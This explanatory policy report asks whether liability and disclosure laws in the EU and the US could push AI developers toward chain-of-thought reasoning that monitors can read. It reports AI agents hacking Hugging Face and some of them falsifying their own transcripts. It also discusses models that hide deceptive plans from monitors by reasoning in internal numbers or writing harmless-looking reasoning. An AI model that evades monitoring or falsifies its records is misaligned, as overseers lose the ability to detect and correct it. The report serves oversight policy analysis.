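# Could legal penalties on opacity steer AI design toward monitorable reasoning?

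## What are opaque AI, monitorable reasoning and a legal penalty on opacity?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by passing numbers through a neural network with billions of adjustable values. Training on huge amounts of text sets these values, and nobody can tell why a model gave an answer by looking at them. Since 2024, the strongest models have written out long stretches of working before they answer, mostly in ordinary language. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, or CoT. A monitor is a person or a second program that reads it for signs of error or misconduct. According to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI models as monitors.

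Developers are free to build models that do more of their work in numbers and less in words, and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors. Bathaee (2018) had already proposed, in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, that when an AI system acts on its own, its owner's liability should depend partly on how transparent the system is. The policy question is whether developers would keep their models' reasoning readable if the law treated opaque systems worse than readable ones.

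### Why hard problems leave a written trail

A model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each token, the numbers that represent the text so far go once through a fixed stack of layers, in what engineers call a forward pass. A single pass can do a huge number of computations in parallel but far fewer in sequence, where each step needs the result of the one before. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes this contrast precise. Results from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only when the model writes a token and the next pass takes it as input.

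A small puzzle shows what follows from this. Suppose we start with 22 and repeatedly halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd, until we reach 1. This takes fifteen steps: 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. No step can begin before the previous one ends, because the choice between halving and tripling depends on the number just reached. A model that must answer at once has to compute the whole chain in one pass, remember the answer or guess. A model with a CoT writes each number down and reads it back, so no single pass has to do more than a line of arithmetic.

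The model needs the written numbers as working memory, and as a by-product, humans can read them too. If the model puts 51 after 17, anyone can see the mistake and where it happened. The LessWrong post *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open…* describes tests built on this puzzle, in which the examiner knows that a correct solution passes through 11, 34 and 17 and checks whether a monitor can find those numbers in the text. A chain this short may well fit inside one pass of a large model, so the argument applies to chains too long for a single pass.

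A proof supports this intuition for the transformer, the network design that nearly all leading models use. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision, answering without a chain of thought, can solve only a narrow class of problems called AC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of simple logic gates can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input grows. If the same network can write T steps before answering, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve.

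Experiments support this. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 result in which a model with six billion adjustable values solved 20.6% of a set of school mathematics problems when it wrote out its steps, and 5.2% after training to answer without them. OpenAI later trained the writing itself. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how its o1 model learned by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. On a 2024 competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Some of that gap comes from the training rather than the extra writing, but OpenAI also found that o1 did steadily better the longer it worked on a problem.

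### Why researchers call the opportunity fragile

The standard statement of what this means for safety is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), a position paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and several smaller groups. The paper gives two reasons why a CoT might reveal misbehaviour. A model needs to write its reasoning down on hard tasks, for the reasons above, and tends to do so on easier ones even when it doesn't need to. The tendency is useful, but it supports much weaker conclusions because a model could lose it without losing any ability.

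Even if a model needs to write out its reasoning, it could in principle use words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues expect the text to be readable by default because models first learn language from human writing and keep its habits. This had held up fairly well in practice. Models that exploited flaws in their tests often wrote things like "Let's hack" first. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* later found that monitors that can read the CoT outperform those that see only a model's actions, and that leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable.

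Korbak and colleagues worried that all of this depends on how companies currently build models. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer does nothing to keep the reasoning in plain English. Training on the CoT itself, for instance to remove offensive content, can produce acceptable-looking reasoning that no longer matches how the model reached its decision. Even training only on the final answers can change the reasoning, because the same network produces both. New designs might carry reasoning forward as internal numbers instead of text. Korbak and colleagues also conceded that some harmful acts need little reasoning, so a CoT with no sign of harm is weak evidence of safety when the model could have acted without one.

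They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety documents that accompany a new model) and consider them when deciding what to train and release. All of this was voluntary. In its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, likewise calls monitorability fragile and lists commercial pressure among the things that could end it.

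### Legible, faithful, monitorable

"Readable reasoning" covers at least three properties, though people often speak of it as one. A law could secure one of them without the others. Legibility is whether a human can follow the text. Faithfulness is whether the text reflects what produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell what the model is doing from its reasoning, actions and any other evidence.

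Suppose a model usually answers B to a multiple-choice question. When testers add the line "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is A" to the prompt, the hint changes the model's usual answer to A. If the CoT clearly derives A without mentioning the professor, it is legible but unfaithful, and a monitor checking it for undue deference will find nothing.

If the CoT contains the sentence "the professor says A, so I will go with A", the monitor catches the deference at once. Faithfulness is still unproven because, as the LessWrong post points out, the model may have used the hint differently from how the text suggests, perhaps only as a last check. If the same admission appeared in a jumble of languages, a program that can translate would still catch it. But the user could not follow it, so it would score badly on the legibility scale in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*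 (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), which runs from 0 for gibberish to 4 for text that is easy to follow.

These gaps turn up in real tests. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, ran a version of the hint experiment in which a monitor correctly separated changed answers from unchanged ones. Seven different analyses of the network's internals could not isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, so whether the CoT was faithful stayed open. (A crude rule that looked only at the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the reasoning text may have contributed nothing.)

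In their other experiment, the monitor failed. It was a panel of three AI judges that assessed a model's analyses of possible security flaws in computer code. The judges saw the code, the CoT, the model's answer and a reference answer, and marked each analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect. They agreed with the human label in 42% of 59 cases, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 53%. In one case, the panel unanimously accepted the model's claim that stray null characters caused a memory overflow. The claim was wrong because all the functions involved stop reading at the same null character. The mistake was visible in legible text, and a human expert who saw the same material caught it.

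### Where opacity comes from

"Black box" covers more than one kind of opacity, and the difference matters for legal purposes. In one kind, described in Bathaee's article, nobody can read the network because its decision-making is spread across thousands of artificial neurons, with no single place that holds the reason. The claim that nobody can read such a network needs a little more qualification than it did in 2018. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a method that trains one copy of a model to turn internal activity into text and another to rebuild the activity from that text, and scores the pair on how closely the rebuilt version matches the original. A close match shows that the text carries information about the activity, but it does not guarantee that a human reader will interpret the text correctly.

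In other cases a firm has readable records but keeps them to itself. When OpenAI released o1, it showed users a model-written summary instead of the raw chain of thought. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and a wish to keep the raw text free of training pressure so that monitoring would work. For an investigator, a summary is a poor substitute for the raw text because, as Li and colleagues note, it can omit the hesitations and reversals that show how sure the model was, and can add coherence that the original lacked. Firms do have respectable reasons for secrecy. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, mention that rivals could train their own models on the raw text and that it sometimes contains dangerous information. They would limit access to vetted outsiders such as accredited researchers and government bodies.

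Some reasoning is also lost because nobody keeps a record of it. A hospital might store a diagnostic model's answer but not keep the CoT after the session ends. If a patient is harmed, a court order could not recover it. Even a saved log does little to stop harm in progress if nobody reads it. After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI said that its CoT monitoring, which had not been running, would probably have caught the activity.

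A judge can order a firm to hand over a secret file, and a statute can require logs, but making an unreadable network readable takes a change of design. A rule that treats secrecy, missing records and unreadable networks as the same problem may therefore produce many documents without changing what developers build.

### What a penalty could look like

An opacity penalty is any legal rule that leaves the developer or user of an inscrutable system worse off than one whose system can be examined. It need not be a punishment in the ordinary sense, and the mildest form shifts the burden of proof. Normally an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, which is hard to do when the product is a neural network. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court treats such a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it. The European Union's Directive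 (EU) 2024/2853 (2024), which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, partly takes this approach. According to Chambers' *The New Product Liability Directive*, a court can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. A company with good records of what its system did can use them to rebut the presumption.

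Strict liability makes the company pay for harm even if it was not careless. *Black Box as a Justification for Strict Liability for AI-Related Damage* (Cvetković, 2025) treats opacity itself as a ground for imposing it. Bathaee had rejected strict liability as a general answer because it is supposed to make people take precautions, and they cannot take precautions against behaviour they cannot foresee. He proposed a sliding scale instead, with liability depending on how transparent the system is, what limits the owner placed on it and how closely the owner watched it.

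A regulator could also fine firms that withhold records or fail to keep them. Such fines address secrecy and missing logs far more easily than the opacity of the network itself.

The harshest penalty is exclusion, either from a whole market or only from public contracts. A developer barred only from public contracts can still sell the same system elsewhere. Bathaee objected to a market-wide transparency threshold because some kinds of AI may be unable to meet it, which would make the rule a ban in practice, and because the cost of compliance would keep new companies out.

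A developer who wants to escape such penalties by changing the product has roughly three options. The first is to keep the CoT readable and the model dependent on it. The second is to build a modular system, in which separate parts do separate jobs and pass each other messages that people can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the points where these messages pass "interpretable bottlenecks". Each part may be opaque inside, but an investigator can see what passed between them. The third is to use interpretable components, whose own workings a person can follow. For example, a lender might use a neural network to extract income and debts from an applicant's papers and leave the decision to a short published formula.

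A developer could also leave the design unchanged and train the model to write harmless-looking reasoning. Korbak and colleagues saw this danger in a related proposal that companies show the CoT to users. They recommended neither for nor against it, because exposure might push developers to supervise the reasoning directly to avoid "prosaic legal and reputational risks", and such training can break monitorability. An opacity penalty would deliberately increase the legal risk.

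## Which laws already put opaque AI systems at a disadvantage?

The law that comes closest to an opacity penalty is the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers only products that reach the market or enter service later than 8 December 2026. (A May 2026 correction changed the date from 9 December.) The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm caused by defective products. A product is defective when it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

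Software counts as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. Recital 13, one of the numbered explanations that precede an EU law's articles, treats AI developers as manufacturers. Developers who never deal with consumers can be liable too. If a company builds another firm's AI model into its product, and a defect in the model makes the product defective, Article 8 lets the injured person sue both companies.

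### How a court would handle an unreadable system

Suppose an insulin pump run by a large AI model delivers four times the right dose. The patient survives and sues the pump's maker and the model's developer.

The patient would probably start by asking for evidence. Under Article 9, once a claimant has shown enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". Saved reasoning text would qualify if it were relevant to the dose. Trade secrecy does not automatically block disclosure, but the court must weigh it and can limit who sees the material. The court can also require the evidence to be presented in a form that is easy to understand, and recital 42 extends the duty to new documents that the company compiles from what it already has. But Article 9 does not require a company to have saved the reasoning, or to explain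 a network that its own engineers cannot read.

Under Article 10(2), a court must presume that the product was defective if the developer withholds evidence it has to disclose. This penalises secrecy, and a developer can avoid the presumption by handing over its files.

Even after both companies hand over everything, the experts may still be unable to tell why the pump chose that dose. When a case is excessively difficult to prove, Article 10(4) of the European Union's text requires the court to presume a defect and a causal link if the patient shows that both are likely. Recital 48 lists machine learning as one source of difficulty, along with causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". The patient doesn't have to explain what makes this system hard to understand. The companies can dispute every point, including the difficulty, and can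 rebut the presumption.

An opaque system's owner therefore risks having to disprove a defect with very little evidence to use. A competitor whose pump kept a readable record might be able to show that the model dosed correctly for a meal the patient had entered twice. (The record could just as well prove the patient right.)

The directive has several gaps. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they don't use professionally. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used it against OpenAI after the hack. Recital 24 excludes pure economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination unless the victim also suffers one of the listed kinds of damage. Recital 13 excludes information from the definition of a product, so a chatbot's developer could argue that bad advice is not a product defect.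 Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a claimant can't win just by pointing to a rival model with more readable reasoning.

One defence could even favour opaque systems. Under Article 11(1)(e), a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The developer of an unreadable model might argue this. Recital 32 weighs against that argument, since it holds manufacturers responsible when they design products that can develop unexpected behaviour. Member states may also remove the defence for particular types of product. Better tools for reading neural networks would weaken the defence too, because the test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, regardless of what the company knew.

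The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled some of these gaps. It would have made evidence easier to get and causation easier to prove in fault-based claims, which can cover kinds of harm that the product directive leaves out. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law, and one wanted it to cover testing and development as well (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough.

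### High-risk duties start in December 2027

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems before they do harm. Its strictest general rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

Article 13 is about as close as the Act gets to a rule on design. It requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the businesses that use them to interpret the output and use it properly. Most of its detail, however, concerns the instructions that come with the system, which must cover matters such as accuracy, limitations and known risks. A lender could receive thorough instructions for a neural network whose workings nobody can interpret. It is unclear whether the requirement to be "sufficiently transparent" would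 ever rule out such a network, and the technical standards that might clarify this are late.

These delays are one reason the EU postponed the rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows a one-year delay for Annex I products, to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their designs change significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This gives a company with an opaque product a reason to launch it before the rules apply and to avoid significant design changes afterward.

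The delay also weakens the product directive. Article 10(2) allows a court to presume a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety rules. Under recital 46, this includes products without the means of logging their operation required by EU or national law. Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, but a claimant can't use that duty to trigger the presumption until it begins, which for the insulin pump is August 2028. The log must help to trace risks and malfunctions, but Article 12 doesn't mention written reasoning, so the pump could comply by storing each glucose reading and dose.

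### Explaining a decision without opening the model

A person who is refused a loan can't use the product directive, but data protection law may help. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Under Article 15(1)(h), people subject to such decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". A company that violates this right risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

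The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these rules broadly. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. In December 2023 (Case C-634/21), the court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so the rules can apply to the scoring company even when a lender formally makes the final choice.

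The second case (C-203/22) began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the personal data. A complex formula would not be enough, because the customer couldn't understand it. A company that says the explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't replace this case-by-case decision with a blanket exemption for trade secrets.

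The words "actually applied" seem to require an explanation that is faithful to how the system reached the score. But the court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company can find that out without understanding its model. For example, it can re-enter the application with an income of €2,300 instead of €2,000 and see whether the refusal turns into an approval. This gives the customer true and useful information about the system's behaviour without making the network any less opaque.

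A company can also avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions without changing its model. If an employee weighs each case and can overrule the model, the decision no longer rests solely on automated processing. Rubber-stamping doesn't count, and since the SCHUFA judgment, neither does relying heavily on a third party's score.

The AI Act narrows this loophole for Annex III systems, except those used in critical infrastructure. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Recital 171 applies this right to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, so having a human reviewer who usually follows the system would not remove it (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 86*). BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues that the explanations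 must let people effectively challenge a decision.

It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the provisions that define a high-risk system were postponed to December 2027, and a company could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then. The duty to explain falls on the business that makes the decision. A bank might demand better explanations from the developer whose model it uses, but the article gives a rejected applicant no claim against that developer.

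### What the EU requires of frontier developers

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have their own chapter in the AI Act, and the Omnibus did not change its timetable. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the chapter on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the office can request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order a company to reduce risks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% is more than €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission took its first step that same month by sending information requests to more than 30 companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

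A developer that refuses to answer or denies access to its model can face a fine. These powers work well against secrecy. But if a model reasons in internal numbers, the office can have full access to it and still be unable to read its reasoning.

Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over the model. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Signatories, including OpenAI, send the AI Office a model report describing the risks they found and what they did about them. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes the code as turning monitorability reporting from a request by Korbak and colleagues into a filing to the AI Office.

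A summary by ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, lists transparency into CoT reasoning as one of several safety measures that signatories to the code can use. Others include filtering the training data and releasing a model in stages. A developer that relies on CoT monitoring to keep a risk acceptable would have to describe it in the report, but one that relies on other measures seems to have no separate duty to report how readable its model's reasoning is.

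The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), the part of the code that covers these risks, contains a principle that could be used more aggressively. Signatories accept that they will often need measures that are at least "the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If the AI Office decided that reading a model's CoT was the state of the art for catching deception, a developer that switched to latent reasoning would need to show that it had a method at least as good. This would penalize opacity, but it depends on how the office interprets a general phrase, and developers don't have to sign the code.

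The Act also requires developers to report serious incidents, but this requirement has already shown its limits. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines the attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 1,200 OpenAI agents, 700 of which took part in the attack itself. OpenAI reported it to the AI Office, but did not report an earlier incident in which its agents flooded a registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords and other credentials. The Act defines serious incidents by their harm to people, property, infrastructure or fundamental rights, so it is uncertain how many cyberattacks count. The Commission's guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind the courts.

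In the Hugging Face case, some of the agents falsified their own transcripts, so even a company that keeps records may have unreliable ones. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. The Act mostly covers models on the EU market, and LawAI thinks the involvement of a second, public model was the more natural trigger for the report. An experimental model with unreadable reasoning might cause a similar incident inside a company without clearly triggering any duty to report it.

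### American disclosure laws

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, and few companies there have to explain what an AI system did, except in fields such as credit, where lenders must give reasons for a refusal. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law leaves AI companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the companies' claims.

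Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they don't, or if they fail to report an incident, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. This could make monitorability indirectly enforceable, because a developer that promised in its framework to monitor its models' CoT would have to do so. But developers don't have to make that promise, and one that plans to build a less readable model has a reason not to.

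SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of incident, one of which is relevant to reasoning. A developer must report when a model deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". LawAI objects that developers can't judge this with any confidence. The other three kinds require actual harm, and one requires at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The report must briefly describe what happened and when, explain why the law covers it and state whether the model was in internal use, but it doesn't have to include any of the model's reasoning.

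The deception rule may even work against readable models. A developer often needs the CoT to tell deliberate deception from a mistake. If the CoT contains a plan to mislead the company's monitors, the developer has something to report, but if the model makes the same plan in its internal numbers, the developer may see only an odd result and can honestly report nothing. The law has a similar weakness where developers use models internally. Every quarter, large developers send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, but LawAI points out that they choose which assessments to do. A developer that looks less closely therefore has less to report. The state has ordered a review of the incident rules, which is due to produce a new definition that covers loss of control.

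New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach as California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws require safety plans and incident reports but leave the form of a model's reasoning to the developer. Illinois has adopted a similar framework.

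The only federal measure is a voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with the White House in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that followed in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company that misses a date faces no legal penalty. None of the published deadlines covers readable reasoning. An auditor could ask to see a model's CoT and criticise the company if there was none worth reading, but the company would be free to ignore the criticism.

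### The real penalty for a frontier developer

Among these rules, only the product directive can make a developer lose a case because its system is too hard to understand, even if the developer kept every record and hid nothing. But the directive is a weak penalty on unreadable reasoning. The presumption in Article 10(4) is based on complexity, and the recital names machine learning in general. A model that reasons in clear English is still a network with billions of values, so claimants can invoke the presumption against it too. The readable model has an advantage only when its developer tries to rebut the presumption, and then only if the court believes that the text reflects what the model did. Businesses that buy AI for coding or office work can't claim under the directive at all.

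Frontier developers face much larger fines under the AI Act, but so far those fines are for withholding information or managing risks badly. They would penalize opacity only if an unreadable model counted as bad risk management, a conclusion the AI Office would most likely reach through the code's "state of the art" principle. Until it does, a developer faces little risk under the Act for making a model that is harder to monitor, as long as it answers the Office's questions, files the reports and openly admits the change.

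## How would a penalty change what a developer chooses to build?

Suppose a company is choosing between two designs for its next AI model. The legible one reasons in text that people can read. The opaque one does most of its reasoning in internal numbers, which makes it cheaper to run or better at its job. If the company cares only about money, it will choose the legible design when the monitorability tax is smaller than the liability that the design avoids:

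t < (p_O × s_O − p_L × s_L) × D

Here t is the tax, p is the chance that the model causes harm, s is the chance that a court then holds the company liable, and D is the damages. The subscripts O and L mark the opaque and legible designs. An opacity penalty that works through the courts raises s_O.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses made-up numbers, a company chooses between a model with readable reasoning and an opaque one. Each has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, so the expected harm from either is $100 million. Claimants win half their cases when they can read the model's reasoning, but only a fifth against the opaque model, because they can't show what went wrong. Readable reasoning costs the company $20 million.

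The legible design then costs $70 million ($50 million in expected damages plus the $20 million tax), while the opaque design costs $20 million. Ordinary fault law, which requires the victim to prove carelessness, therefore rewards opacity.

Suppose a legislature introduces a presumption against opaque systems, and claimants start to win 90% of their cases against them. The opaque design now costs $90 million, so the company switches to the monitorable one. If the tax were $50 million instead of $20 million, it would switch back to the opaque design.

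In the example so far, readable reasoning prevents no accidents, so a penalty that makes the company switch designs only adds to its costs. But if a monitor reads the CoT and prevents half the accidents, expected harm under the legible design falls to $50 million and expected damages fall to $25 million.

| Law and tax | Does monitoring halve the harm? | Cost of legible design | Cost of opaque design | Company's choice |
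|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault law, $20m tax | No | $70m | $20m | Opaque |
| Presumption, $20m tax | No | $70m | $90m | Legible |
| Presumption, $50m tax | No | $100m | $90m | Opaque |
| Fault law, $20m tax | Yes | $45m | $20m | Opaque |
| Presumption, $20m tax | Yes | $45m | $90m | Legible |
| Presumption, $50m tax | Yes | $75m | $90m | Legible |

Under fault law, the company would choose the opaque design even if readable reasoning were free and halved the harm, because it would expect to pay $25 million in damages with a readable record and $20 million without one. The presumption overshoots in the other direction, making the company accept a tax of up to $65 million to prevent $50 million of harm. In *Restraining ChatGPT*, a law-and-economics study of the EU's proposals, Sarel similarly worries that tying liability to regulatory duties may lead companies to over-comply just to avoid lawsuits.

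The EU's actual presumption also covers legible models. If it raised both s_O and s_L to 0.9, and monitoring prevented no harm, the legible design would be worth its $20 million only if the company's records brought s_L back below 0.7.

### Does opacity really protect companies in court?

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) identifies 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. Claimants often can't justify their request without the information they are requesting.

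Access to a program's code can matter a great deal. After a court ordered disclosure of a similar DNA program's code, an audit found that the program ignored some weakly informative parts of the DNA, which overstated the likelihood of guilt. The published method did not reveal this. Cen and colleagues also report that settlements often followed when courts forced companies to disclose flawed systems. These disputes were about readable code that companies kept secret. A claimant who won access to an unreadable network could still learn little from it.

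Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), thinks that legal scholars exaggerate the problem of opacity. Courts can judge a driver who causes a crash without explaining how the driver's brain works, and they can likewise judge an AI developer by its testing, its safeguards and its decision to release the model. Claimants are already taking this route. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, says that OpenAI rushed the product out over the objections of its safety researchers. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly. Austin reports in *The Case that Will Rewrite AI Laws in Products Liability?* (2026) that a California court grouped twelve cases against the company in February 2026.

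Causation is harder to prove this way because, even if a company carelessly skipped some tests, the claimant must show that those tests would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan concedes that this objection has more force than the general complaint about black boxes. A chain of thought could help if it showed a recurring error that an ordinary test would have caught.

### Readable reasoning is also evidence for the claimant

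In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant records from the other before trial, a process called discovery. A briefing by the law firm Spencer Fane, *Prompts and Production* (2026), explains that prompts, outputs and usage logs fall under the same rules as any other electronic record. News publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement obtained an order for 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs. A judge upheld the order despite OpenAI's privacy objections, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *Are AI Chatbot Prompts Discoverable?*. In a similar case, the music generator Udio must give Sony a sample of its logs by 18 December 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026) reports that the two companies hired a neutral statistician to help make the sample representative.

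Those orders concern what users typed and what they received, not a model's private reasoning. The research project Failure First sees no serious argument for exempting that reasoning from discovery in the United States, though its analysis is not a legal opinion. A company could still object that producing millions of reasoning logs would cost too much for the size of the case. It could also claim legal privilege for tests its lawyers commissioned, which gives it a reason to run its most worrying tests through lawyers.

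The reasoning's value as evidence is less clear. Suppose the insulin pump in the previous section delivers a dose even though its CoT includes "this is four times the usual dose". The patient's lawyer would argue that the product detected the danger and carried on. The developer could reply that the text does not reflect how the model reached its decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), which argues that a CoT is not reliable evidence of a model's inner workings, raises the concern that such findings will help developers disclaim responsibility, but it leaves the legal question open. A developer that had told regulators it relied on CoT monitoring would have trouble dismissing the CoT as unreliable in court.

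A readable record can also increase the damages. If it shows that the company knew about a danger, American juries can award punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim. Suppose that, in the example without monitoring, this made the expected award against the legible design 50% larger. That design would then cost $95 million, including the $20 million tax, and the company would choose the opaque design, which would cost $90 million, despite the presumption.

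Merely having the records may create a duty to use them. In 1932, an American court held a tugboat's owner liable because the boat lacked a working radio, even though most tugs had none. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that, by the same reasoning, an AI company that has safety logs and risk assessments must act on them. OpenAI admitted that CoT monitoring would probably have caught the Hugging Face hack. That admission would help a claimant, and a company with a model whose reasoning was unreadable would never have had to make it.

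Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Catastrophic Liability*. They argue that good documentation lowers a responsible developer's liability, and they cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers said it could also make insurance easier to get. But that research concerned documents that companies write about their own management. A chain of thought is much riskier to hand over because nobody at the company has checked its contents.

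Both sides may be right about different companies, and the penalty would have the least effect on those whose models' reasoning most needs monitoring. Suppose a careful developer reads the CoT, halves the harm and can usually show that it acted reasonably, so claimants win only 20% of cases. Its legible design costs $30 million, compared with $90 million for an opaque design under the presumption. A careless developer ignores the CoT, prevents no harm and expects to lose 95% of cases because of the record. Its legible design costs $115 million, so it stays with the $90 million opaque design. Even if no company could ever rebut the presumption, the opaque design would still be cheaper, at $100 million.

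### What if the evidence is missing?

Courts have long punished parties that destroy evidence. In the United States, a company must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it deletes them, the judge may impose sanctions, which can include telling the jury to assume that the records would have hurt the company (an adverse inference). In July 2026, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, news publishers asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT conversation logs and hiding for two years that it had tools for searching its data.

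This raises the chance of liability for a company that deleted its model's readable reasoning, but a company whose model reasoned in internal numbers never had any text to delete. If courts punished only deletion, developers would have one more reason to avoid creating the text. Companies can also delete records routinely before anyone threatens to sue. The law firm Anderson Kill points out that an earlier order in the OpenAI case left out temporary and deleted chats.

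Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would go further and let courts draw an adverse inference or shift the burden of proof when a log is missing or self-serving. The log would mainly record what the user asked, what the system did and whether it checked with the user. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and while he slept it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A list of messages would show that the agent never asked for his approval, so no one would need to know its reasons. A developer could keep such a list for an opaque model as easily as for a legible one.

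Yao's rule would therefore penalise bad record-keeping without doing much about unreadable reasoning. To influence the design, courts would have to count the lack of readable reasoning against a developer, even one that had kept every record its model produced. They would then have to decide how much readable reasoning is enough.

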